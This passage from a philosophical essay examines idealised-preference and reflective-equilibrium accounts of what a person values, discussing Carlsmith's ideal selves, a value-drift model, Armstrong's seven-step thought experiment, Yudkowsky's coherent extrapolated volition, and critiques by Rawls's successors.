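He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of maximising paperclips is written in one place in its software. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and then check that the goal was still there. Human wants, beliefs and habits of thought are too tangled for such a check. If Nora's values are whatever emerges from the idealisation, nobody can look them up beforehand and make sure that the procedure preserves them.

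Carlsmith imagines a persuasive novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to her regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. To know what her ideal self would want, we need to know whether that self has read the novel.

One possible test is to distrust any method of persuasion that would work whatever its message, as hypnosis might. But the novel passes this test, because it works through its content, and the test counts against some ordinary attachments. Someone who loves her home town would probably have loved a different one if she had grown up there.

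Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure. The theorist could choose it independently of the person's attitudes, based on the person's actual attitudes, or based on the person's idealised attitudes.

If the standard is set independently of the person's attitudes, full information is the most attractive choice, because someone who has it has nothing left to find out. But Carlsmith thinks that a fully informed version of himself would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this self recommending a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute things he has no concepts for. The idealised self compares it to happiness, or to abstract jazz, but says it probably isn't conscious. It also says that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". Carlsmith can't tell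 whether his idealised self has discovered something precious or has stopped caring about anything he cares about. We wouldn't decide whether to put a dog down by asking what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy, and it isn't obvious why the method should work better for people.

Full information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. If Nora values both loyalty and honesty for their own sake, learning more facts may not settle which matters more. The theorist could add that her ideal self is calm, or prefers simple principles, but would then have to explain why her judgment is better when she is calm than when she is passionate. The theorist could also borrow methods from subjects where we can check the answers, such as the preference for simple theories in science. Carlsmith asks why methods that are good at finding independent truths should suit ethics, which has none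 according to idealising theories.

Choosing the idealising procedure by Nora's actual attitudes gives her a say in how she is idealised, as Rosati's proposal does. But Nora may be as undecided about procedures as she is about everything else. Telling her to use the one she favours is then like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to put the question to a vote. Her answer may also depend on arbitrary influences, such as the weather or which books she read first.

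Even a clear preference about procedures is just one more preference. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire is likewise a desire, and a theorist who always sides with it needs a reason. And if Nora's present view of good reflection decides everything else, nothing can show that the view is mistaken. Some people would happily choose a procedure that locked in their childhood beliefs. If Nora found that her favoured procedure would make her give up her friends, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

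We could instead ask which procedure Nora would choose if she were idealised. But this is circular, because we would first have to know how to idealise her. One way to avoid the circularity is to accept any procedure that Nora would endorse after going through it.

Carlsmith objects that too many procedures pass this test. Someone who brainwashed Nora into caring only about paperclips could probably also get her to call the brainwashing enlightenment. This might not even take extra effort, since a person who cares only about paperclips has good reason to be glad of whatever made her care about them. The reader of the egoist novel approves of having read it for much the same reason. Self-approval is therefore very weak evidence for a procedure, although its absence is stronger evidence against one, as when everyone who goes through a course of reflection comes out wishing they hadn't.

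A more cautious theorist might add checks. Ten copies of Nora could think about her values for a thousand years, taking no step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years' thought. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, since more checking might always reveal a mistake. The lack of a clear stopping point is a serious problem for a theory on which the result makes things valuable, because what is good for Nora could then depend on an arbitrary number of copies. It matters much less to someone who just wants better advice than they could give themselves.

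Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, because no hypothetical self can settle the matter for them. When a friend worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self. This means people aren't bound by an ideal self who seems like a stranger to them. But if Nora may reject any ideal self she dislikes, her ideal selves are only advisors, and the theory no longer has a standard by which rejecting one could be a mistake.

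### How small differences can grow

A person's final values may also depend heavily on where they started. In an invented model, x is the weight, between 0 and 1, that someone gives to other people's welfare. In each round of reflection, she replaces x with

*x + x(1 − x)(x − 0.4).*

If x is above 0.4, her remaining selfishness seems unfair to her, and she raises the weight. If x is below 0.4, her sacrifices seem pointless, and she lowers it. The factor x(1 − x) makes the revisions smaller as x approaches 0 or 1. If she starts at 0.42, for example, she first adds 0.42 × 0.58 × 0.02, or about 0.005.

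| Round | Starting at 0.38 | Starting at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.343 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.582 |
| 15 | 0.096 | 0.869 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 0.997 |

Two people who start with nearly the same values end up far apart, one an almost complete egoist and the other giving nearly all the weight to other people. The model has fixed points at 0 and 1, and an unstable one at 0.4. Near 0.4, each round increases a person's distance from it by about 24 per cent, so she stays there only if she starts at exactly 0.4.

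The order of events can also change where someone ends up, even if her starting values and the events themselves are the same. Suppose that reading the egoist novel lowers x by 0.04 whenever it happens. Someone who starts at 0.42 and reads it straight away drops to 0.38 and drifts towards 0. If she reads it after ten rounds instead, she drops from 0.58 to 0.54 and still drifts towards 1.

The model shows that a procedure can be deterministic and applied without error, yet still produce a result that tells us very little about the person. It doesn't show that real reflection works like this. In the model, someone who ends near 1 might have started at 0.41 or at 0.95. If we could measure people's present weights only to within 0.05, we couldn't predict which way someone who measured 0.42 would go.

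### Approving every step but not the path

No revision in the table's two histories changes x by more than 0.07. Someone content with any change smaller than 0.1 would therefore accept every step from 0.42 to almost 1, though she might have been appalled if someone had proposed the whole change at the start.

Stuart Armstrong illustrates the problem in "Mahatma Armstrong", a thought experiment he posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2013. It follows seven versions of himself:

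1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to favour humans, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to every living thing.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
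6. Armstrong 6 thinks that anything can be beautiful to the right observer, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Each version approves of the next, but Armstrong 1 would be horrified by Armstrong 7. This is possible because each version judges the next by its own values, and Armstrong 6 approves of Armstrong 7 by values that Armstrong 1 doesn't share. Approval of each step would imply approval of the whole path only if the judges' values stayed the same in the relevant respects, and the procedure is meant to change those values.

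Some of the reasoning in the story is poor. Several commenters on the post point out that a vague boundary between living and non-living things doesn't show that the difference is unimportant, and that more intelligent selves should notice this. That makes the story less likely, but better reasoning wouldn't guarantee a good ending, because two of the selves could reason perfectly and still give different weights to things they value for their own sake.

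Armstrong denies that Armstrong 7's values deserve any credit for having developed from his own. He thinks torture could make him accept almost any values, and those would also have developed from his present ones. An imaginary critic objects that Armstrong wanted to follow the path that ends at Armstrong 7. Armstrong answers that now he knows where the path leads, he must change it.

But he doesn't know which step to change. One commenter imagines showing the story to an AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which transition it should have forbidden and by what general rule. The user admits they aren't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make them a little more intelligent. The AI then asks for a rule for deciding which ways of making people more intelligent are safe.

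Another commenter suggests rejecting any change if the person would now find its eventual results unacceptable. This would stop Armstrong 1 from becoming Armstrong 7, but the commenter concedes that a committed racist would use the same veto to stay racist. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

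Perhaps the first and seventh selves could debate, and the seventh self's values would count only if the first self were convinced. This test would have to exclude hypnosis and manipulation, so applying it would require knowing what counts as fair persuasion. We still don't know whether the seventh self could fairly recommend the egoist novel.

Armstrong 1 may have to refuse even the modest increase in altruism he wants if he can't control his successors. If he can control them, he can tell them never to stop valuing life. That instruction seems sensible, but it makes part of his present outlook permanent, and he may be as confident about some of his mistakes as he is about the value of life.

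### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's own proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, combines features of fixed and updating standards. Programmers would have the AI work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. They would not give it a list of moral principles.

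Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, which is a corrected preference. Fred also decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but in fact out of hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, so the term now also covers something closer to a reflective preference.

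Yudkowsky uses three terms for ways extrapolation can become unreliable. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

The greater these are, the less the AI should do based on the result, and the AI should heed warnings more readily than positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's lives with them. This rule would keep Carlsmith's remote self from building his mirrors. Its implications for the puppies are less clear, because the remote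 self also warns against creating them.

The wishes must also agree across many people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

The proposal is partly fixed and partly open to revision. The programmers choose the first procedure and apply it to humanity as it is at one time. Within the extrapolation, the imagined people learn, argue and change, and they may rewrite the procedure or replace it with something that doesn't extrapolate anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky therefore calls the first procedure an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what solution people want.

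In a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) describes the AI as extrapolating our volition once and then acting on the result, which might be a set of goals that we would be willing to give to a superintelligent machine. On this reading, the standard is S = I(P₀), although working out I involves many imagined revisions. People who actually change their minds fifty years later would affect the standard only if the original extrapolation had given them a way to do so. That is possible, since Yudkowsky wants the procedure to leave options open where humanity hasn't yet made up its mind. So the first extrapolation also determines how much the standard will update afterwards.

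This makes the starting procedure very important, and Yudkowsky tries to keep irreversible choices out of it. For example, he rejects starting with a separate extrapolation for each individual, because a collective procedure could later decide to give everyone their own, while separate procedures could not redesign the rules that govern how they interact. He also worries that infants whose wishes were extrapolated alone might never want to grow into ordinary humans.

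He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would protect people against something like Armstrong 7, but a judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000.

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion, and he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That is sensible for an engineer who needs a satisfactory outcome. But he also says he would call his own extrapolated answer "the right answer", and if two acceptable procedures gave him different answers, he would have no grounds for calling only one of them right. He also mentions an unsolved problem. The AI's decisions would help shape the future it consults, so the calculation could become circular.

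### Judgments that survive every counterargument

It may be possible to define a person's considered view without describing the steps that lead to it. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) define it this way for people who ask an analyst for help with a decision. A person's *deliberated judgment* contains the claims that she could still support after considering every relevant counterargument.

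The framework relies on her own opinion of the arguments, which may vary with her mood and the other arguments she has in mind. An argument is *decisive* if there is no perspective she could take from which she would think another argument defeats it. A claim is *justifiable* if a decisive argument supports it. It is *untenable* if, for every argument in its favour, some decisive argument defeats that argument from all her perspectives. Her deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable claims.

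Suppose she expects rain because the forecast predicts it. She then remembers that forecasts are often wrong, which seems to defeat her argument, until she reflects that they are right more often than not. She can now argue that the forecast predicts rain and, though fallible, is right often enough to rely on. If nothing defeats this longer argument, her deliberated judgment includes the belief that it will rain, even if she would have denied it before hearing the argument.

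Whether the deliberated judgment can change depends on which arguments count. Cailloux and Meinard say that it is unique and fixed if all possible arguments count, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody can fully examine such a standard. If only the available arguments count, people can use the standard, but it can change when someone thinks of a new argument.

Even a person's fixed deliberated judgment needn't give one answer to each question. If two forecasters she trusts equally disagree about whether it will rain, and she knows of nothing else that bears on the matter, both "it will rain" and "it won't rain" are justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard consider this useful, because an honest analyst should tell a client when incompatible options are equally well supported. Other claims may be neither justifiable nor untenable.

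They prove that every claim will be one or the other if four conditions hold:

- If she wavers about whether one argument defeats another, there is some further argument that defeats the first. Her mood alone never makes the difference.
- If a decisive argument answers an objection, she will accept a version of the original argument with the answer included.
- No argument has infinitely many counterarguments.
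- Arguments don't defeat one another in circles or in endless chains.

Cailloux and Meinard call these conditions "quite heroic" and prove the same result from weaker ones, which apply mainly to a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic. But the conditions don't guarantee a single answer. The two forecasts satisfy them, since neither defeats the other, yet both claims remain justifiable. For a unique answer, the person must also find that at most one of the competing claims has a decisive argument for it.

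The case of the egoist novel does not meet the conditions. Before reading it, the altruist thinks that her reasons for helping strangers defeat the case for egoism, and afterwards she thinks the reverse. If both perspectives count, the two arguments defeat each other in a circle, and neither is decisive. This is more cautious than making her judgment depend on the last book she reads. But unless she has another decisive argument, her deliberated judgment will not settle whether she should help strangers. The theorist can settle it by leaving out her perspective after reading the novel, but has to justify doing so.

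In practice, an analyst also doesn't know every argument. In another of Cailloux and Meinard's examples, a politician wonders whether to propose spending more on biodiversity than on foreign relations. A large survey suggests that voters would support this. The analyst has found replies to two objections, that the survey's measure is too rough and that biodiversity is too abstract to value. The analyst can ask the politician whether she accepts these replies, but not about an objection that nobody has raised.

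### Whether different paths would converge

The hopeful reply to worries about starting points and order is that neither might matter in the end. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about the people who may build powerful AI, reports that some researchers think something like this. In their view, if someone does the job correctly, it shouldn't matter who, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", a common destination for everyone who reflects properly.

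Carlsmith thinks this may be so, and that partial agreement could be enough for many purposes. Nora's possible ideal selves might disagree about whether she should become a doctor or a musician, but none of them wants her to spend her life eating bricks. Eating bricks would then be a mistake, even though no single ideal self has the final word. Similarly, the word "bald" is useful although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald.

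But people can converge for reasons that have nothing to do with them. In the numerical model, people who start at 0.42, 0.6 and 0.9 all end near 1. A researcher who studied only those three would find agreement and might never learn about the people who start below 0.4. The agreement also depends on the number 0.4 in the formula. If it were 0.5, the person who starts at 0.42 would drift towards 0. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that the process would be flawed if a huge number of moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints. Another replies that good searches often have far fewer endpoints than starting points.

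Both could be right, depending on what the procedure is for. We should expect people with very different starting points to end up in the same place if the procedure is meant to track an independent moral truth. But if it is meant to reveal what Nora in particular wants, her result should differ from that of someone who wants something else. We would learn nothing about her from a procedure that made everyone agree by turning them into the same person.

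Good evidence for convergence would therefore have to come from more than one kind of comparison. We would want to know whether the same person reaches similar conclusions after meeting the same arguments in different orders and talking to different people. We would also want to vary the procedure, for example by giving more weight to simple principles or to strong feelings. Simulations can test simplified versions of these comparisons. Studies of real people would need to include different cultures, since people who grew up with the same ideas may agree for that reason alone. The result would have more support if people who hadn't yet gone through the process accepted it after hearing the reasons, because the process itself would be less likely to have caused their approval.

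Without such evidence, someone might still act as if all good paths converge. If they do, Nora loses something by keeping her present opinions, and if they don't, it supposedly makes no difference which path she takes. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that this argument works only for people who don't yet have firm values. If Nora is already devoted to her friends and the paths don't converge, an arbitrary path could lead her to lose something she has good reason to protect. The commenter suggests that such a person could choose a procedure she is fairly confident won't change her convictions much, and use it for the questions on which she is still undecided.

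## Reflective equilibrium, where the data are revised to fit the theory

Nora could test any new moral principle against her surest convictions. When the two conflict, she has to decide which to give up. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after she has adjusted each to the other, and philosophers also use the term for the process of reaching that state. Full-information theories don't change the actual person, but in reflective equilibrium Nora herself may give up a judgment because it conflicts with a principle she drew from her other judgments. In this report's terms, that is feedback, and it is a deliberate part of the method.

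### From Goodman to Daniels

Nelson Goodman described the method in 1954 to explain how people can justify rules of logic. In his account, people change a rule if it allows inferences they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

Rawls starts from *considered judgments*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person makes these when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well. She is reasonably well informed, she isn't frightened or upset, and she has nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls also sets aside hesitant judgments. He then looks for principles that account for the remaining judgments and extend to new cases.

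Suppose Nora wants to work out when it is wrong to lie. She starts with four judgments:

- A salesman shouldn't lie about a car's brakes.
- It is right to lie to a violent man who asks where his wife is hiding.
- A doctor may tell a dying patient that he will recover, if the truth would upset him.
- Nora's sister was wrong to say that their father was well, when he was ill, so that Nora could concentrate on her exams.

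She first tries the principle that lying is always wrong. It conflicts with her judgment about the violent man, and she is much surer of that judgment than of the principle, so she drops the principle. Next she tries "lie only when it prevents more harm than it causes". This fits the first three judgments but excuses her sister, since Nora could have done nothing for her father and the news would have ruined her exams. She still thinks her sister was wrong.

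Nora's third principle is "never lie, except to stop someone from doing a serious wrong". By this principle, the sister was wrong to lie, but so was the doctor. Nora could add an exception for doctors, but she can't see why her father's illness was her business if a patient's own illness isn't his. So she changes her mind about the doctor, and her judgments now agree with her principle.

This is close to a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, in which a person fits principles to her initial judgments and makes only minor changes to the judgments. Rawls and Norman Daniels described the narrow version but recommended a *wide* one, in which Nora also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about, for example, personal identity or the role of morality in society. She can also use imaginary devices, such as Rawls's choice behind a veil of ignorance or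 an ideal observer. Firth's observer would be one more proposal for Nora to test, and would have authority only if it fitted her judgments after wide reflection.

One of Nora's background beliefs is that adults should run their own lives. This belief supports her third principle, because a lie can take a decision away from someone. It also suggests that people may choose not to hear bad news. She therefore adds an exception for anyone who has asked others to keep the truth from them, which makes some of the doctor's reassuring lies acceptable again.

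Daniels requires a background theory to have some support of its own. Nora's belief that adults should run their own lives gives her principle extra support if it rests partly on what she thinks about marriage and medical consent, but not if it rests only on her four judgments about lying. Daniels compares this with how scientists distinguish a law from a generalisation that happens to fit the observations so far, by checking whether the proposed law fits with connected theories.

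A principle can lead someone to change her judgments even when it conflicts with none of them. *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston 2010) quotes a remark to this effect that Rawls made in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* and left out of the revised edition. Rawls calls moral philosophy "Socratic", because we may want to change our judgments once we see the principles behind them, "even though these principles are a perfect fit". Nora might notice, for example, that all her judgments about small everyday lies fit the rule that lying is fine if nobody will find out. Seeing the rule written down could make her ashamed of several of those judgments, even though it describes them perfectly.

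### Equilibrium for now and equilibrium at the end of reflection

Nora's equilibrium covers only the cases and arguments she has considered so far, and new facts can upset it without any change in her values. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, report a legal example from Manuel Cordes. The double jeopardy principle in British law barred courts from re-examining a case. Cordes argues that people gave it up because DNA testing brought it into conflict with their convictions about particular cases. The principle had matched those convictions only together with older beliefs about what evidence re-examining a case could produce.

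Rawls also describes a far more demanding state, in which a person has considered every principle she might plausibly conform her judgments to and all the relevant philosophical arguments. He doubted that anyone could reach it. It resembles the fixed version of Cailloux and Meinard's deliberated judgment in this respect.

"In reflective equilibrium" can describe an updating standard or a fixed one. If Nora says her view of lying is in equilibrium today, she means she knows of nothing that still conflicts with it. If she says it would survive all possible reflection, she is making a prediction about arguments nobody has thought of yet, and today's equilibrium is modest evidence for that prediction.

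Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, treat reflective equilibrium as a demanding ideal that people can approach by degrees. They also accept that there may be more than one equilibrium, even for a single person. Someone with limited time has to choose which conflicts to deal with first, and that choice may affect where she ends up. She may also face a tie, for instance between a simpler principle and a more precise one, that no theory of justification could be expected to break. They compare this with rival approaches to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each of which does better than the others by some standards and worse by others.

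This is a good reply if the question is whether Nora's beliefs are justified, because two people can be justified in believing incompatible things. It helps less if the aim is to define what is right, or what is good for Nora, as whatever she would accept at the end of reflection, because her reflection may have no single endpoint.

David Copp objects that even one person's standard will change over time, since she can change her mind while all the relevant facts stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the method is meant only to justify beliefs. A belief can become better justified as it comes to fit with everything else a person thinks, without any change in the moral truth, if there is one.

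### Protected judgments and free revision

Critics have attacked the method both for letting people change their starting judgments too little and for letting them change the judgments too much.

R. M. Hare read Rawls as treating considered judgments as a fixed set of facts that principles must fit. Peter Singer, in a 1974 article, thought Rawls aimed to describe a person's moral sense, much as a linguist describes what a native speaker knows about her language. On that reading, Nora could correct a judgment only if it was a slip. Hare and Singer both suspected that many of our moral judgments come from prejudice or a religious upbringing. If so, a method that protects those judgments also protects the prejudice behind them. Richard Brandt complained that the process "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

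A slaveholder might believe that his slaves are his property and also that cruelty is wrong. He notices that some of his punishments are cruel, so he adopts the principle that owners should be kind. His judgments and principles now agree, and he still owns slaves. If the method requires only the changes needed for consistency, he doesn't have to revise his views any further.

If someone seeking reflective equilibrium may revise any judgment, he could pick any theory, such as that only people born on a Tuesday matter, and bring all his judgments into line with it. His judgments would agree perfectly with the theory, but that agreement would give nobody a reason to believe it. Singer argued in 2005 that if no moral intuition is immune from revision, wide reflective equilibrium is no longer a distinctive method of justification.

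Nora could reach agreement even more easily, without changing any judgments. If her judgments are consistent, she could write them all down and call the list her theory. Beisbart and Brun rule this out by requiring the principles to have the virtues of a good theory, such as simplicity and wide scope. For a moral theory, these include being definite enough to apply. A list of Nora's past verdicts isn't simple, and she couldn't use it to judge a new case.

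The same requirement is part of their reply to Brandt. A person has to revise her judgments to remove contradictions, to make her theory simpler or broader, and to make it fit background theories. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had objected that someone might accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of reds, along with a principle that licenses it. Adjusting those two beliefs to fit each other would never expose the error. But a gambler who also has good reason to accept probability theory has to give them both up.

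The slaveholder's case is harder because his background theories may include the claims about race that his neighbours use to defend slavery. He may have good evidence against those claims or very little. Whether the method corrects him depends on what else he believes and how widely he looks for evidence and arguments.

### Respecting a judgment without keeping it

If Nora may revise any judgment, something still has to stop her from adopting the Tuesday theory. Beisbart and Brun say she must respect her starting judgments, because otherwise she could change the subject without noticing. Someone who denies that promises have any normative force, for example, hardly has a theory of promises. Nora can still revise a great many judgments, and needn't keep changes to a minimum, as long as the result is about what she set out to understand.

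Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that someone who gives up a judgment must be able to say why, and that the explanation must make it plausible that the new view is still about the same thing. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, they add that the new view should show why the old judgments seemed as reasonable as they did. Nora can do this for her old judgment about the doctor. She had been thinking about the patient's distress, and had overlooked that he had a right to know about his illness. They deny that any formula, such as a maximum percentage of changed judgments, could settle how much revision is too much, though a computer model of the method has to put a number on how faithful the result is to the starting judgments.

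They also say that Nora has to respect only her *input* judgments, which are those she starts with and any she later forms through observation, memory, further reflection and so on. If she accepts a verdict about, say, lying to customs officers purely because her current principle implies it, that verdict isn't an input. She can't use it to show that her theory is still about lying, since the theory produced it.

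The two requirements pull Nora's view in opposite directions. Baumberger and Brun call the pull from her input judgments "conservative" and the pull from the aim of having a good theory "progressive". In an equilibrium, her judgments and principles must agree, and the two pulls must be in balance.

I think this answers the charge of triviality, because the Tuesday theory can't explain why anyone ever thought cruelty to people born on a Wednesday was wrong. It also leaves room for large reforms. A slaveholder who comes to think slavery is wrong is still thinking about how people may treat one another, and he can explain his old view by his income and upbringing.

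But staying on the same subject is a weak constraint for someone who wants to know what a particular person values. One example is the altruist who read Carlsmith's persuasive novel and became an egoist. Baumberger and Brun would say that a theory permitting unrestricted egoism isn't a moral theory at all, so she has changed the subject if her question was about morality, but not if it was about how to live. She can also explain why altruism once appealed to her, perhaps by saying that her parents praised her for sharing. She has then met the requirement to respect her old judgments, even though she has given up almost all of them.

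### Credibility that doesn't come from agreement

Goodman and Israel Scheffler concluded in the 1950s that coherence can strengthen credibility that beliefs already have but can't create it. A well-made novel, for example, is coherent, but that gives nobody a reason to believe it. Beisbart and Brun build this into their account of reflective equilibrium by requiring that at least some of the judgments have *independent credibility*, meaning credibility that doesn't come from their fit with the rest. This credibility needn't be enough to justify any judgment by itself.

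An invented example with witnesses shows how weak evidence can add up. A traffic light was either red or green, with equal odds beforehand, and several witnesses report independently that it was red. If each witness is right with probability r, the probability that the light was red after n of them agree is

*rⁿ / (rⁿ + (1 − r)ⁿ).*

With witnesses who are right 60 per cent of the time, one report makes the probability 0.6, two make it 0.69 and five make it 0.88. If the witnesses are only guessing, so that r is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many agree. If they are right only 40 per cent of the time, five matching reports reduce it to 0.12.

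The formula also assumes that the witnesses haven't influenced one another. A witness who first says "green" and then changes his story after hearing the others adds nothing to their evidence. Similarly, Nora changed her judgment about the doctor to fit her principle, so she can't count their agreement as further evidence for the principle.

Baumberger and Brun warn against confusing independent credibility with the credibility a judgment had at the start. Nora may form a credible new judgment halfway through the process, perhaps after a friend describes what it was like to learn too late that she was dying. A judgment that was credible at first may stop being so when Nora learns where it came from. Beisbart and Brun leave it to theories of memory, perception, testimony and intuition to explain which judgments have independent credibility and why.

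Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that the method of reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify moral beliefs. A person might be calm, well informed and confident, have nothing to gain, and still judge that we are morally required to kill people at random. Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment concern only how someone makes it, so this one would count. If the person's other beliefs fit with it, it might remain in their final equilibrium. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the judgments people start from need to be justified, or at least reasonable.

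Many defenders of the method don't want such a filter at the start. They think a person should consider all the relevant theories before deciding what counts as a justified belief. Filtering early can also exclude judgments worth keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. Rawls's rule against hesitant judgments would exclude the ones that might have changed this person's mind.

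Beisbart and Brun give two replies to the underlying worry. The first is that only the final state has to contain independently credible judgments, so bad ones can drop out along the way. The second is that a normal person's sense of what is credible tracks actual credibility reasonably well, which anyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume. The random killer's system would then fail the test because his central judgment, however strongly he believes it, has no credibility to amplify.

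This largely concedes Kelly and McGrath's point. Nora differs from the killer because some of her judgments deserved belief before she began comparing them to reach equilibrium. The process is still useful to her, since it can combine many weak reasons and expose a judgment that fits badly with the rest. But she can't use it to tell that she isn't like the killer, who would also report that everything fits.

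Norbert Paulo's 2020 criticism applies even to people with ordinary moral views. He calls moral judgments unreliable if they vary with factors that the people making them consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they hear two cases. Experiments have measured this instability, including among professional philosophers. One defence of reflective equilibrium is that it needn't rely on intuitions, since its input also includes memories, perceptions and the conclusions of earlier reasoning. Paulo answers that people hold faulty judgments whatever the source, so the problem remains even if the inputs aren't called intuitions.

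Defenders can treat the psychology as a background theory. If Nora learns that order affects people's judgments, she can consider the doctor before her sister, and then her sister before the doctor. This is sensible, but if her two answers conflict, she can infer from a theory of order effects only that at least one is wrong, not which. She may have to set both aside. Folke Tersman accepts a similar loss when he argues that a judgment disputed by one's equals shouldn't count as considered. More theories will fit the smaller set of judgments that remains.

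Paulo also thinks that reflective equilibrium settles nothing, because it can absorb every criticism as one more background theory. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, says that this charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method still rules out treating any class of judgments as justified in advance, or excluding any class of considered judgments from the start. It is therefore a substantive position about justification, but it gives Nora little guidance about her sister and the doctor.

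### How scientific data differ

Rawls compared considered judgments to facts we can use to check a proposed principle. Scientists also reject observations that conflict with a good theory, so Nora may seem to be doing nothing unusual when she gives up her judgment about the doctor.

A theory can change what people conclude from data without changing the data. The moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. We know from astronomy that its size hasn't changed, so we stop believing that it is bigger when it rises. But it still looks bigger, and a complete theory has to explain why. Similarly, an astronomer who decides that a telescope was faulty will ignore a reading, but the number stays in the logbook, where a later astronomer can reconsider it.

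When Nora changes her mind about the doctor, she may lose the judgment she was testing her principle against. If someone asks her next year whether the doctor may lie, she will say no, and she may not remember ever having thought otherwise. Her judgments would then fit her principle partly because the principle had changed them. Accepting astronomy doesn't change how the moon looks in this way, since it still seems larger near the horizon.

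Beisbart and Brun distinguish an intuition from a commitment, since something can still seem right to a person who thinks it is false. Nora's sympathy for the doctor might persist in this way after she revises her judgment, like the moon's misleading appearance. They exclude such rejected intuitions from the input, which makes sense if the question is what Nora should believe. Baumberger and Brun require her to explain her discarded judgments, and her explanation would partly serve as a record of them, provided that she remembers them accurately.

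Another option is to use judgments that the theory has had no chance to alter. Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers test their principles against the public's judgments about particular cases, because philosophers' own judgments are rarely independent of the principles they favour. This protects better against circularity, but the philosopher then adjusts her principles to fit other people's judgments, and those people don't adjust their judgments in return.

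Eggleston suggests a way to keep both a judgment and a theory that conflicts with it. Utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person is sometimes right, as in the case of Thomson's sheriff. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, the judgment that it is never right counts against utilitarianism. In what Eggleston calls *practical equilibrium*, a theory can also fit a judgment by implying that it is good for us to hold it. Utilitarians can say that it is good for people to hold this judgment, because a society without it would be frightened and miserable.

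The proposal makes sense for someone who already finds utilitarianism convincing and wonders whether she can live with it. It is much weaker as a test of the theory, because a utilitarian can approve of any false belief that is useful. Eggleston accepts that this kind of harmony is only a necessary condition, and that the main reasons for adopting a theory must come from elsewhere.

### A person's outlook or the moral truth

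Whether it matters that the data change depends on what the method is for. Eggleston reports that Scanlon distinguishes a *descriptive* interpretation, on which the aim is to describe accurately the moral view a person or group already holds, from a *deliberative* one, on which the aim is to decide what to believe. Scanlon gives priority to the deliberative interpretation.

On the descriptive interpretation, the method tracks an existing outlook, so changing that outlook is a fault. A linguist describing a dialect can ignore slips of the tongue. But if its speakers read the linguist's grammar and start to follow it, the grammar's new accuracy won't show that it was right about how they spoke before. Joseph Raz makes the related point about Rawls's filters that someone trying to describe our moral capacity has no good reason to leave out some of our moral judgments at the start.

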